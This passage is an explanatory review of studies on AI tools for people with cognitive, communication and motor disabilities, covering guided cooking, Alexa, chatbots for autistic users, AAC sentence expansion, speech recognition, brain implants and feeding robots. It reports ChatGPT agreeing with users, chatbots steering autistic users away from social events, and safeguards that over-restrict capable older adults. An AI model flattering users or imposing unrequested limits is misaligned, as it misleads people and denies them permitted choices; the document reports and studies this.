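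Twelve people with mild dementia did the task first alone and then with guidance. Their reported median time fell from 134.75 to 92 seconds. Their median score for how much help they needed from the assessor, where lower is better, fell from 4.25 to 1. Both changes were statistically significant, but their reported sizes are doubtful. The median of 12 whole-number scores cannot be 4.25, and each reported median equals the top of the range given for the middle half of the patients. The figures are probably upper quartiles, which describe the slower and less independent patients rather than the typical one.

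A more serious weakness is that everyone did the unaided run first, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. The seven healthy participants got no faster on the second run, but they had little room to improve because their first took only about half a minute. The score for completing the steps correctly did not improve significantly, largely because most patients already had full or nearly full marks without help.

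The system's average usability score was 80.5, far above VOICE-COG's 56.3. But caregivers filled in some of the system's questionnaires, and people used it only once, for a few minutes with researchers in the room, whereas VOICE-COG's users had their device for 12 weeks.

Siow's system told people what to do at every step. A good human helper may hold back to let the person think. In *How does it feel to be helped using minimal cognitive assistance*, Gagnon‐Roy, Bier and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with five people who had a moderate or severe brain injury. Occupational therapists, not machines, helped them cook. A therapist would start with an open question such as "What could you do next?", then give a more specific cue and finally demonstrate the action if necessary.

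All five participants liked the help overall, and most felt more independent because they had time to think. One woman said that "basically, I managed on my own", although the therapist had prompted her throughout. The method also caused problems. James, who spent three hours making a lasagne, began to doubt himself when the therapist asked whether he was sure. Brian sometimes did not know what a question was about and needed a direct instruction. Four of the five liked the idea of technology giving similar help, but James wondered whether it could be as efficient as a person. A device would have to distinguish someone who is thinking from someone who is stuck, which is harder than recognising objects.

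### Nine months with Alexa

Longer studies can show whether people keep using a tool once it is no longer new. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) describes an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. She had given up on a tablet because its menus and icons were too difficult. She made roughly 600 to 850 requests or replies to Alexa in a typical month, most often to play music.

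Alexa also reminded her by name to do tasks such as taking her medicine or putting on her glasses before going out. She completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 prompts (95%), including all 270 medication reminders. Before that, when a caregiver reminded her, she took her medicine about half the time.

This is an impressive change for her, but the earlier figure is an estimate, not a count. The study also didn't compare the prompts with a simple alarm, which would have been just as punctual. Completing every prompt is a better measure of success for medicine than for other things. A woman who ignores a reminder about her glasses may have decided she doesn't need them, but her decision would still count as a failure.

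She became better at using Alexa, and the share of commands she had to repeat fell from about 20% to under 10%. She still had some problems because the software required words she did not normally use, such as "notification". Sometimes her music was so loud that Alexa did not detect her request to stop it. As she gained confidence, she tried to have conversations with Alexa, but these often failed. After hearing the evening's television schedule, she might ask why a certain programme was missing. Alexa treated each question separately, so it would reply that it did not understand. Newer assistants based on language models can keep track of a conversation, which should help, although Senette notes that there is hardly any evidence yet from people with Down syndrome.

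She also said good night to "my Alexa" and worried that relatives who used it would change its preferences. Such attachment may make a tool more enjoyable but also make a breakdown or change of product more upsetting.

### Autistic people and people with ADHD

The evidence on autistic people's use of chatbots comes mostly from their own accounts. Ma and colleagues analysed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025 by people who identified as autistic. They used ChatGPT to plan, to draft text, to look for hidden meanings in other people's messages and to calm down in a crisis, as when one person wrote to it from a public swimming pool when overwhelmed. Several valued not having to hide their autistic traits from it. The posts show the variety of uses but not how common or successful each one is.

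Advice can influence decisions in ways the user cannot see. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots give different advice to people who say they are autistic. They wrote everyday dilemmas, each linked to a stereotype about autistic people. In one, the user is tired after work and asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The researchers first checked that a model's advice changed when the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite. Then they compared the advice with and without a mention of autism, collecting 345,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

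When the user mentioned autism, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people the team interviewed found such advice supportive. Others found it infantilising and feared it would keep vulnerable people from meeting their social needs. The test cannot show which advice was right, because whether a tired person should go home depends on the person. But someone who mentions a diagnosis to get better advice would not know that doing so had made the model more likely to recommend staying in. Newer models may behave differently.

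Most studies of assistive technology for ADHD still concern children rather than adults, according to *Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies for Adults* (2026). One exception is *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD*, in which Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) describe Tether 2.0, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tether asks about a project, turns the answers into a checklist with times, and keeps a record so that the user can resume work after an interruption. It also monitors which programs are open and how long the computer has been idle, and uses this to prompt people who seem to have lost focus.

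Prompting people when their keyboard is idle may distract those who have only paused to think. Shah and colleagues say their findings suggest that Tether 2.0 helps people start tasks, split them up and return to them, while reducing mental effort. But the findings come from a survey of experts who watched a video of the tool and from hands-on use by one engineer with ADHD, so we can learn very little from them about whether it would help other people.

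### When help becomes dependence

One autistic person in the study by Ma and colleagues used ChatGPT for more and more messages until they could not send an email without it. They felt that other people were dealing with "literally just computer algorithms interacting with people through me" rather than with them. In *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, Armstrong (2026) describes a similar pattern in a woman with anxiety and depression but no reported cognitive impairment. She came to rely on ChatGPT for emails, social situations and decisions, and grew increasingly uncomfortable handling them alone. A single case cannot show whether ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence or her anxiety led her to use ChatGPT.

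Dependence is not always a problem. People depend on glasses and wheelchairs and are not expected to practise going without them. Ma and colleagues worry that people who leave all their planning to ChatGPT will lose the skill, but the social media posts they studied cannot show whether this happens, and some users turned to ChatGPT because they had never been able to plan reliably. It is more worrying if people can no longer tell whether a plan or message reflects what they want, because then they cannot correct it. ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users increases this risk. Some autistic users warned others not to ask it whether they were autistic, since it would probably say yes.

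A tool can prompt users to think before they accept its output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of doing this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. A design that focused on the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing cognitive load, but users thought a design based on "what if" questions was more helpful. This was not a study of disabled people, and a question that takes most users little effort might be too much for someone with a brain injury.

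A tool can also teach people to plan instead of planning for them. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, describes a four-week chatbot course that taught adults with attention deficit to set a goal, plan, act and check the result. Their impulsivity symptoms fell by 0.83 standard deviations, a large effect. This doesn't show whether they finished more of their daily tasks.

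### Five kinds of safeguard

Designers who worry about bad advice or over-reliance often restrict what a system will do. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such restrictions affect older people with cognitive impairment. The study covered 45 people, 22 with mild, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe impairment. The participants used medical question-answering assistants, memory exercises, health apps and companion chatbots. The researchers interviewed 31 of them. Doctors and relatives described the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment.

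The interviews revealed five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Example | Difficulty for users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on answers | An app gave a dizzy man several possibilities and told him to contact a doctor | Another man wanted only a general idea, not an appointment |
| Approval by another person | An app required a second person's face scan to change a reminder time | The user had expected to change it himself |
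| Questions that make the user think | An app asked a man who had lost his medicine whether he had opened a certain drawer | Repeated questions wore people out |
| Limits on companionship | A chatbot broke off long conversations and suggested doing something else | Some people found the chatbot more convenient than human company |
| Warnings and privacy controls | An app announced that it was recording | One man did not understand what this meant and felt uneasy |

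Almost all the people with mild impairment complained about safeguards. They could still judge many everyday matters, and they noticed when a system treated them as if they could not. One man with dizziness seemed to trust the app more because it did not give a definite cause for his symptoms. But he objected when a system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity", he said. A level of caution based only on his diagnosis would therefore be wrong for either medical questions or everyday choices.

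Safeguards meant to make a system accessible can also add up until they make it harder to use. One woman with mild impairment said that tasks she used to complete alone now took many steps and involved other people, and that managing all this was a huge burden.

The same restrictions took away fewer decisions that people with severe impairment could still make, since many could not compare options or judge whether a suggestion was safe. Their caregivers worked through the choices and told them what to do next, and a doctor or relative checked the AI's advice before anyone acted on it. Caregivers saw this as useful protection. But the study did not count errors or injuries, so it cannot show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

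### Why silence is not consent

People with severe impairment rarely complained about the safeguards, but Meng and colleagues give several explanations other than satisfaction. These people used AI less often, so they ran into fewer restrictions. They asked it for simpler things, such as the next step in a task. Caregivers pressed the buttons and dealt with the annoying parts. Some may also have been unable to recognise a restriction or put an objection into words.

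To consent to a restriction, a person must understand it and be able to refuse it. One caregiver said of a woman in her care, "She just does whatever she's told." The woman's compliance doesn't show whether she agrees. A man with moderate impairment, by contrast, understood and accepted limited answers. He told the researchers that he would once have been angry about them, but that he could feel himself slowing down and "this kind of limited information is just right for me".

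If researchers judge a system by complaints or caregivers' satisfaction, it may appear to improve as its users lose the ability to object. Meng and colleagues suggest measuring how often users start an interaction, understand the output, and question or change a suggestion. For people who speak little, researchers could also watch for signs such as turning away from the device, although a caregiver would still have to interpret them.

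### The dignity of risk

Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis for the idea of "dignity of risk", that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and accept reasonable risks. Other adults may eat badly, spend foolishly or ignore their doctor without having to prove they are competent. On this view, someone allowed to make only safe choices isn't really choosing, and a diagnosis of mild impairment doesn't justify treating a person so differently from other adults. Protection also carries risks. One man said the constant questions made him not want to use the app, and a person who leaves a restricted app may turn to an ordinary chatbot without those safeguards.

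Those who stress safety reply that a person accepts a risk only if they understand it. Someone who follows an AI's wrong advice about a dose, believing it is right, has not chosen to take that risk. One doctor in the study worried about patients absorbing unsuitable information and wanted to stop it at the source. Another valued human approval because a doctor, unlike a chatbot, is accountable for a decision.

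The two sides disagree less about particular decisions than it seems from these arguments. Most people would agree that changing the time of a television reminder shouldn't require a face scan, and that a chatbot shouldn't double the dose of a heart medicine unchecked. Cases in between are harder, such as when a man with moderate dementia wants to turn off his reminders to drink water. Whether he should be able to depends on how serious and reversible the harm could be and whether he understands it when he decides, neither of which can be judged from his diagnosis alone.

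### Support that changes with the person

Meng and colleagues propose systems that adjust their safeguards over time. A system could switch from questions to direct answers when the user seems tired, or require fewer approvals for someone who regularly makes sound everyday decisions. It could explain why it requires a relative's approval and let the user mark certain decisions as their own. Clinicians could help set the limits. The therapists in the study by Gagnon‐Roy and colleagues already worked similarly, giving more help only after a lighter prompt had failed.

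None of these studies tested an AI system that makes such adjustments, and automatic ones could misjudge the user. Meng and colleagues suggest slow replies as one sign of tiredness or confusion, but a user may also be slow because they are attending to a boiling kettle or thinking hard. If the system responded by taking over, it would discourage the effort it was meant to support. It would be safer to offer more help, let the user decline it, and leave any lasting loss of control for the user, a caregiver and a clinician to discuss.

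People could also say, while their impairment is mild, which decisions they want to keep and whom they would trust with the others. This would give caregivers some guidance. But the man who found limited answers "just right" would have rejected them before his condition worsened, and a system that followed his earlier wishes would now give him more information than he wants.

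## How does AI help people with limited movement write and speak?

Language models can greatly reduce the number of selections a person makes to write a sentence. In a small Google study, two men who typed with their eyes wrote roughly 30% to 60% faster with this help. Speech recognition still makes many mistakes with severely slurred speech, although training on recordings of such speech helps. A fast, fluent sentence may differ from what the person meant to say, and tests of speed don't measure this.

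### Why each selection is costly

To type by gaze, a person looks at each key on the screen until the software accepts it. The Google study *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) included two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. One of them took about 3.5 to 5 seconds per key, while people typing on a phone by hand took about half a second. Gaze typing usually produces fewer than 10 words a minute, compared with up to 190 for speech.

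Typing with a single switch can be even slower. Frisch, Wade and colleagues explain in *It's Complicated* (2026) that a person using Nomon, a typing system for switch users, may have to press several times before the software can identify the letter they want. Some AAC users manage about two words a minute. The effort can cause fatigue and eye strain, and correcting mistakes can take up much of a person's time.

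Word prediction helps people write faster. In a test of *Thrivaad*, a 2026 system for spelling with the eyes, writing "fever" took 44 seconds letter by letter and 10 seconds with prediction. But reading the suggestions takes time, even when the right word isn't there. Older prediction software also considers only the last few words, so its correct guesses tend to be short.

### From initials to a sentence

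A large language model can use the whole conversation to guess a full sentence from very little typing. With SpeakFaster, the system in Google's study, the user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom". After each letter, the software sends the initials and the conversation so far to the model, which returns its five most likely sentences. The user selects one and the device speaks it.

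Cai and colleagues trained versions of Google's LaMDA, an old model by 2026 standards, on about 1.8 million examples from public dialogues. They reduced sentences to the first letter of each word and trained the model to recover the originals. Many sentences share the same initials, so the model uses the earlier conversation to tell them apart. In simulations, initials alone were enough for about two thirds of sentences when the model had that conversation, but only about half as many when it did not. The device therefore needs access to what the other person says.

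If none of the five sentences is right, the user can spell out part of a word or replace a single wrong word with one from a list. They can also spell everything in full, so they can write sentences the model would not predict.

Another system, KWickChat, builds sentences from a few keywords. This can save more typing than entering the first letter of each word, but it leaves more of the meaning to the model. From "doctor Tuesday no", a model could produce "I can't see the doctor on Tuesday" or "No, the doctor is coming on Tuesday". Initials give the user more control because they fix the number and order of the words.

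### Counting the selections

The table shows four ways to write and speak "I saw him play in the bedroom". The times are rough estimates based on one of the men with ALS. They assume 4 seconds for an ordinary selection, 12.7 seconds to read the suggested sentences and choose one, and 7 seconds to choose a replacement word.

| Method | Selections | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Spell every letter | 30 (23 letters, 6 spaces, "speak") | 120 seconds |
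| Type initials and find the right sentence | 8 (7 letters, the sentence) | 41 seconds |
| Type initials, then replace "backyard" with "bedroom" | 11 (7 letters, the sentence, the wrong word, the right word, "speak") | 56 seconds |
| Type initials, then spell "bedr" | 14 (7 letters, "spell", the word, 4 letters, the sentence) | 77 seconds |

One wrong guess adds 15 to 36 seconds, but the user still finishes long before someone who spells every letter. However, most people who type by gaze already have word prediction. In Google's simulation, an ordinary predictive keyboard saved 48% of selections. At that rate, this sentence would take about 15 selections, hardly more than the 14 in the last row. A single wrong guess can remove most of the advantage over a predictive keyboard. If the user doesn't notice "backyard" before the device speaks it, they have to write another sentence to correct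 it.

### Google's test with two men with ALS

Neither man could speak or move his limbs, and both typed with their eyes every day. One practised with SpeakFaster for about four hours and then tested it in a laboratory study. He typed some replies from a script and made up others. He used SpeakFaster for some dialogues and his usual keyboard, which had word prediction, for the rest. The other man wrote 27 phrases of his own with SpeakFaster over six days. The researchers compared his speed with that of his everyday typing over six months.

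| Participant and task | Usual keyboard (words per minute) | SpeakFaster (words per minute) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, scripted replies | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Laboratory, own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% (not statistically significant) |
| Field study, own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

On scripted replies, the man in the laboratory saved 36% of selections with SpeakFaster, compared with 23% on his usual keyboard. The other man saved 32% with SpeakFaster. On his usual keyboard, he made 14% more selections than there were characters in his finished text, presumably because of corrections.

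Both men saved much less than the 66% of actions that the researchers simulated for an ideal user. They made typing mistakes, and the man in the laboratory sometimes overlooked the right word in a list. The paper's abstract says SpeakFaster saved 57% more actions than a predictive keyboard in simulation, but the rates in its results (65.7% for SpeakFaster and 48.2% for the keyboard) give an improvement of 36%.

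The team also tested SpeakFaster with 19 people who did not use AAC and typed on a phone by hand. They needed far fewer keystrokes but were no faster. According to the study's preprint, *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users* (2023), they saved about 1.4 seconds of typing per word but spent about 1.7 seconds on extra work such as reading suggestions. The gaze typist in the laboratory saved 11.2 seconds of typing per word and spent 5.2 seconds on the extra work. Expansion helps most when each selection is slow, so a test with non-disabled typists can fail to show that a tool is useful to people who type slowly.

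The gain in speed is plausible, but its size is uncertain because there were only two users. The field comparison was also between short test conversations and everyday talk with relatives and caregivers, and the everyday talk may have been harder to type. Sentences were limited to ten words.

### Newer ways of typing

Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended the approach to other kinds of input. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a system in which people blink to narrow down groups of letters while a language model speeds up typing and corrects errors. Ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as with three existing methods, but they wrote only four short requests, such as "Hot" and "Curtain". *LowKeyEMG* (2025) reads muscle signals through the skin and lets people type with seven or fewer keys, which could suit someone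 who can make only a few reliable movements.

Some users want to keep writing letter by letter, but most large language models predict chunks of words rather than single letters. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) examines how to get accurate letter predictions from these models.

Longer suggestions won't help everyone. On Nomon, showing more options can increase the number of presses needed to choose one. Frisch and colleagues suggest that software could detect when someone makes many corrections and rely less on its predictions. Cai and colleagues expected SpeakFaster to help people who use switch scanning but did not test this.

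### Why speech recognition fails on slurred speech

Dictation lets people write without having to select anything, if the software can recognize their speech. Many people with limited movement also have dysarthria, slurred or effortful speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles that control speaking. Their consonants may be imprecise, their vowels distorted and their rhythm unusual. Speech recognition software learns to match sounds to words mostly from typical speakers, so it may match these sounds to the wrong words. Dysarthria also takes several forms that distort speech differently, so a system that works for one may fail on another.

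Researchers usually measure mistakes with the word error rate. They count the words the software replaced, left out or added, and divide the total by the number of words the person said. If someone says "please turn on the kitchen light" and the software writes "please turn the chicken light off", it has left out "on", replaced "kitchen" and added "off". That is three errors in six words, a rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

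According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), earlier studies often found speech recognition error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe dysarthria.

Developers can reduce errors by training a model further on recordings of dysarthric speech with correct transcripts. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects such recordings. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings from this collection by speakers with Parkinson's disease. Whisper performed well on mild dysarthria. For the most severe group, its word error rate was 7.9% on commands to a digital assistant but 30.5% on spontaneous speech.

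A person in that group could probably set a timer by voice but would have to correct nearly one word in three when dictating a letter. If they make corrections with eye gaze or a switch, dictation may save little effort. Mistakes can also have worse consequences when a voice command moves a robot or starts a computer-use agent.

Newer models still have difficulty recognising dysarthric speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) analysed 11,218 recordings that people had rated for severity from 1 (normal) to 7. Every model's performance fell most steeply between ratings 2 and 3, so even fairly mild dysarthria can make recognition less accurate. Training models to use context as well as sound corrected 17% to 20% of the pronunciation errors, but one model made enough new errors to cancel the gain. The average ratings went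 no higher than about 5, so the results don't cover the most severe dysarthria.

Speech recognition can also be trained on the user's own voice, but the user must first record enough speech, which may exhaust the people who need it most. Switching to a synthetic voice doesn't always help either. One person in the American Foundation for the Blind survey called automatic captions "horrible" at transcribing speech from some AAC devices.

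### Implants that decode attempted speech

Some people who cannot speak clearly still produce the brain signals for speech, and an implant can turn these into text. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Software estimates which sounds he is trying to make, and language models turn them into words. Over nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 using a head-controlled mouse. The newest version got 99.2% of words right when he copied sentences from a screen. In everyday use, 53.3% of sentences were completely correct at first, he corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so 99.2% accuracy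 in daily life would have made roughly 92% of them perfect. Fatigue and older versions of the software may explain part of the gap. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that two earlier implants, each tested with one participant, reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about a quarter of words wrong. The man's implant connects to a bulky computer system by wires through the skin, and trained caregivers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day. Paradromics (2026), which is developing a fully implanted device, announced in September that one participant, its first, had used it to speak in her own words.

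### Does the sentence still say what the person meant?

Rejecting a wrong suggestion takes more selections, so a tired person may accept a sentence that is only roughly right. The listener hears a fluent sentence and can't tell which parts the speaker chose.

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try live suggestions from a language model. Participants thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted them to match their own style. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that AAC users in Valencia's research also worried that others would see them as lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-generated replies.

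People who spell out every word may still not get to say what they want, because a reply, such as a joke, can arrive after the conversation has moved on. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), some AAC users were willing to give up some control over the wording to make a joke in time, while others worried about authenticity. The University of Maryland College of Information's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* imagines a user who gets a laugh by choosing an AI-written line about a friend's "check engine" light instead of composing one.

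Tobias Weinberg, the lead author of *I, Robot?*, has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He and his colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on seven months of his typed conversation, and he used it for three months. He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%). He can type on an ordinary phone keyboard, but a person who needs four seconds per letter might accept many more. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied so much in both cases that the difference is hard to interpret.

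The model could sound very much like him. It mixed English and Argentine Spanish as he does, and helped him explain his research to new acquaintances. But it also drew him towards familiar topics and phrases. Once it completed a sentence with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not intended to say this, but accepted it because it was accurate and helpful. Weinberg and colleagues treat the frequent acceptance of whole suggestions as a sign that the model matched his intent, but this example shows that a person can also accept a suggestion because it gives them a new idea.

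The model also changed what he typed. While collecting the training data, he avoided swearing and dark jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them. His listeners often read his screen as he typed, and they sometimes mistook the model's suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

### Control over the voice

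The sound of a synthetic voice also affects whether people feel it represents them. Hanuschock and Silverman report on 27 AAC users in the American Foundation for the Blind survey. Eight in ten said that people always or mostly understood their AAC voice. But only 52% said it represented them somewhat or very well, and 22% (just six people) said it did not represent them at all.

Many of the 19 people who suggested improvements wanted a more human-sounding voice that expressed emotion better. One wanted an AI system such as Claude to be both a voice and an "intellectual advocate" that would put complex ideas into accessible language. Having AI reword messages could help this person express themselves better.

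Others want something different. In *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026), a study of nonbinary people who use speech-generating devices, one participant wanted an uncanny voice. Another wrote, "Its my voice and i want the power." Participants also described people who rushed them or wouldn't wait for an answer. Faster software may help, but listeners can also solve part of the problem by waiting.

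### What designers propose

AAC designers have begun to consider these concerns. *Let's look before we leap*, a position paper from the AAC app company AssistiveWare, points out that statistically likely text may not match a user's intent or style, especially when they want to say something unusual. A model that predicts ordinary requests well may be least helpful with a complaint, a private joke or an unpopular opinion.

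One remedy is to let people accept only part of a suggestion. Weinberg's app showed its suggestion in grey after the cursor, and he could tap the last word he wanted to keep. He could also turn suggestions off. These options give the user more control, but someone who types by gaze would still have to read the suggestion and select the last word to keep.

Frisch and colleagues, who include a developer at the AAC company Smartbox, argue that researchers should measure intent and control as well as words per minute. Tests in which people copy set phrases make errors easy to count, but they don't measure whether people can express their own thoughts. They suggest recording when users edit a suggestion and when they settle for one that is close enough. Tests should also include names and other words that a model is unlikely to predict. After using a system for some time, people could review their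 messages and rate how well each one expressed what they meant and how much control they had over it.

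## Do assistive robots work in people's homes?

Feeding robots have fed a few disabled people whole meals at home, and these users valued deciding for themselves what to eat and when. But each bite was slow, and someone still had to cut the food, set up the robot and fix problems. The home tests had only one or two participants each, and researchers tested some of the newer AI features mainly on people without disabilities.

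### One bite, step by step

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a robot arm that mounts on a wheelchair or a hospital table, holds a fork and has a camera near its wrist. They designed it with two men who have quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). Users control it from a web page on their own phone or tablet, by touch, voice or a mouth joystick.

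The robot first holds a camera above the plate, and the user selects a point on the piece of food they want. An image model draws three possible outlines around that point, and the user chooses one. The model doesn't need to identify the food. A slip of the finger or a bad outline can send the fork to the wrong piece.

Next, the robot picks up the food using one of seven fork movements. It may miss or drop the food, and a user who cannot move their hands can't remove hot food from their lap. Keely, Franco and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kiri-Spoon* that ordinary forks and spoons require too much precision from a robot. Their soft plastic spoon curls around the food and flattens again at the mouth. Four people with physical disabilities and a carer tried it on Obi, a commercial feeding robot, and more food reached their mouths than with a standard spoon. The soft spoon doesn't work well for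 large, flat foods such as bread and lettuce.

The robot then finds the user's face and moves the fork towards the mouth in a straight line. The user may be chewing, coughing or turning to answer a friend, and may be unable to lean back or push the arm aside. Reflections on one man's forehead made the software detect faces in the wrong place until a carer put a cap on him. In some lighting, he didn't let the robot approach by itself because he didn't want it near his eyes.

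The user must be able to stop the robot. This one has a pause control on the web page and a separate emergency button within the user's reach. A spoken "stop" is not enough, because people who operate their devices by voice or with a mouth joystick cannot do so while chewing.

### From a spoken request to a movement

The feeding robot Obi normally has two buttons, one to choose a bowl and one to scoop from it. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) connected Obi to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, so that people could ask for food in their own words.

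Suppose the user asks for a big scoop of yoghurt, slowly. Speech recognition turns the request into text, which the software adds to a prompt that describes the robot, lists the food in each bowl and names the commands the model may use. The model returns a short program: set the speed to 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, set a deep scoop, scoop from bowl 2, move to the mouth. The software checks that the numbers are within the permitted range, and Obi runs the program.

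The model chooses the order of the arm's movements, but the developers fixed their paths in advance. This prevents the model from generating a dangerous swing of the arm. But it also means that the spoon goes to where the user's mouth was during set-up, even if they have since turned their head.

The researchers tested VoicePilot with 11 residents of an independent living facility, aged 72 to 91, none of whom was disabled. Each tried five set tasks, with up to three attempts at each, and then ate freely for seven minutes. Only six got the robot, Obi, to feed them quickly on the first attempt. Nine got three scoops in a row within three attempts, and all 11 got a scoop from one bowl followed by a scoop from another. Five people asked Obi to mix foods, which it had no command for. The model met two of these requests by having Obi scoop from one bowl after another.

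The average usability score was 73 out of 100, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 95, and six people complained of inconsistent responses. A newer model would probably write the right program more often, but scoop sizes would still vary because Obi has no camera to detect how full the bowl is. More than half of the participants strongly agreed that they would use the robot if they could not eat independently, but they had to imagine that situation. People with slurred speech might have more trouble than these residents did, because speech recognition software often gets their words wrong.

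*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to change how a robot behaves throughout a meal. The robot follows a kind of flowchart of checks and actions, which the model edits when a user asks for a change, such as moving back after each bite so that they can see their friend. The model can make only certain kinds of edit, and other software checks the result for safety before the robot uses it. Users can also create their own signals. One man chose to hold his mouth open for a long time, because an ordinary open-mouth signal would have triggered the robot whenever he talked.

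### Limits the language model cannot change

If the model misreads a request, the worst result should be an unwanted bite, not an injury. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops moving towards the face if the sensor on its fork measures more than 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. The limit is 4 newtons for most other movements and much higher for stabbing food. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the sensor and the emergency button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The robot stops if it goes half a second without confirmation that these checks have passed.

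Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, separate safety rules from preferences. Developers set the safety rules in advance, such as keeping at least 10 cm from a person while holding a knife. The language model writes only the preferences, such as not blocking the television. The controller then chooses the movement *u* that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*u* − *u*planned‖² + Σ *s*ᵢ²

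The first term measures how far the movement departs from the planned one. Each *s*ᵢ measures how far the controller relaxes a preference, so the robot can block the view of the television if necessary, but doing so incurs a penalty. The safety rules have no such term, so the controller cannot relax them.

Such limits depend on correct measurements. A distance rule fails if the camera loses track of the person, and a feeding robot has to touch its user anyway. A force limit doesn't prevent a robot from gently delivering a spoonful of granola instead of yoghurt, which could choke someone who has trouble swallowing.

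### Whole meals at home

Robots had fed people at home before language models were involved. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests with nine people with motor impairments and a successful trial in the California home of one user, Henry Evans. Nanavati and colleagues say that robot cost about $400,000 and their own cost about $50,000. Of the well-known commercial feeding devices, only Obi (about $8,600) and the Neater Eater (about $6,500) are still on sale.

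Nanavati's team first tested their robot on a university campus with six people who need help with eating. The fork picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%), and almost all of these bites reached a place where the person could eat them. But researchers had to step in 24 times, at least once during every meal, for example to move the plate or restart the software. Usability grades ranged from A+ to F, and the F came from the answers of a man who already had a way of feeding himself that did much of what the robot did.

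One of the six, a co-author of the paper, then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself all ten meals. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only half of the meals. In the others, he took over and steered the arm more often. When face detection failed, he found a resting position for the arm from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from being dependent at meals to needing only supervision. He could eat while watching television or while a carer did the laundry, but not while working, because using the robot took too much of his attention.

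Before their home test, Jenamani and colleagues showed videos of their robot to 21 people who need help with eating, and discussed what each would want from it. The participants wanted to be able to adjust the robot from meal to meal, to understand what it would do, and to be safe when its behaviour changed. One worried that if he looked away, the robot might try to feed him wherever his head was.

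Two of the 21, a woman with multiple sclerosis and a man with a spinal cord injury, were co-authors. In January 2025, each ate three meals with the robot over five days, including one in front of the television and one in company. Both finished their meals with little help from the researchers and said they felt more independent and in control than with a human carer. People who have spent years helping to design a robot know it well and want it to succeed, so a new user might have more difficulty.

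### Testing on people who can push the arm away

Carers often decide when to offer the next bite by watching the person chew, talk and move their head. Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this in *WAFFLE*. The user wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor. Twice a second, a model estimates how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot advances the fork if the estimate is at or below a threshold, normally six seconds, and otherwise stops. Users can raise the threshold to make the robot advance the fork sooner.

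The team trained the model on data from 14 people without motor impairments, who sat in a wheelchair with straps that restricted their movement. Another 15 people without impairments then compared WAFFLE with a robot that fed them every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouth. When they ate alone, 13 said WAFFLE's timing was right, compared with nine for the open-mouth method and none for the fixed interval. During conversation, only eight said WAFFLE's timing was right, the same as for the fixed interval. Still, 13 of the 15 ranked WAFFLE first overall.

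The model's predictions were off by an average of 2.83 seconds. Always guessing the average time would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of 3.25 seconds. People may have liked WAFFLE mainly because it paused when they chewed or spoke, which doesn't require accurate time predictions.

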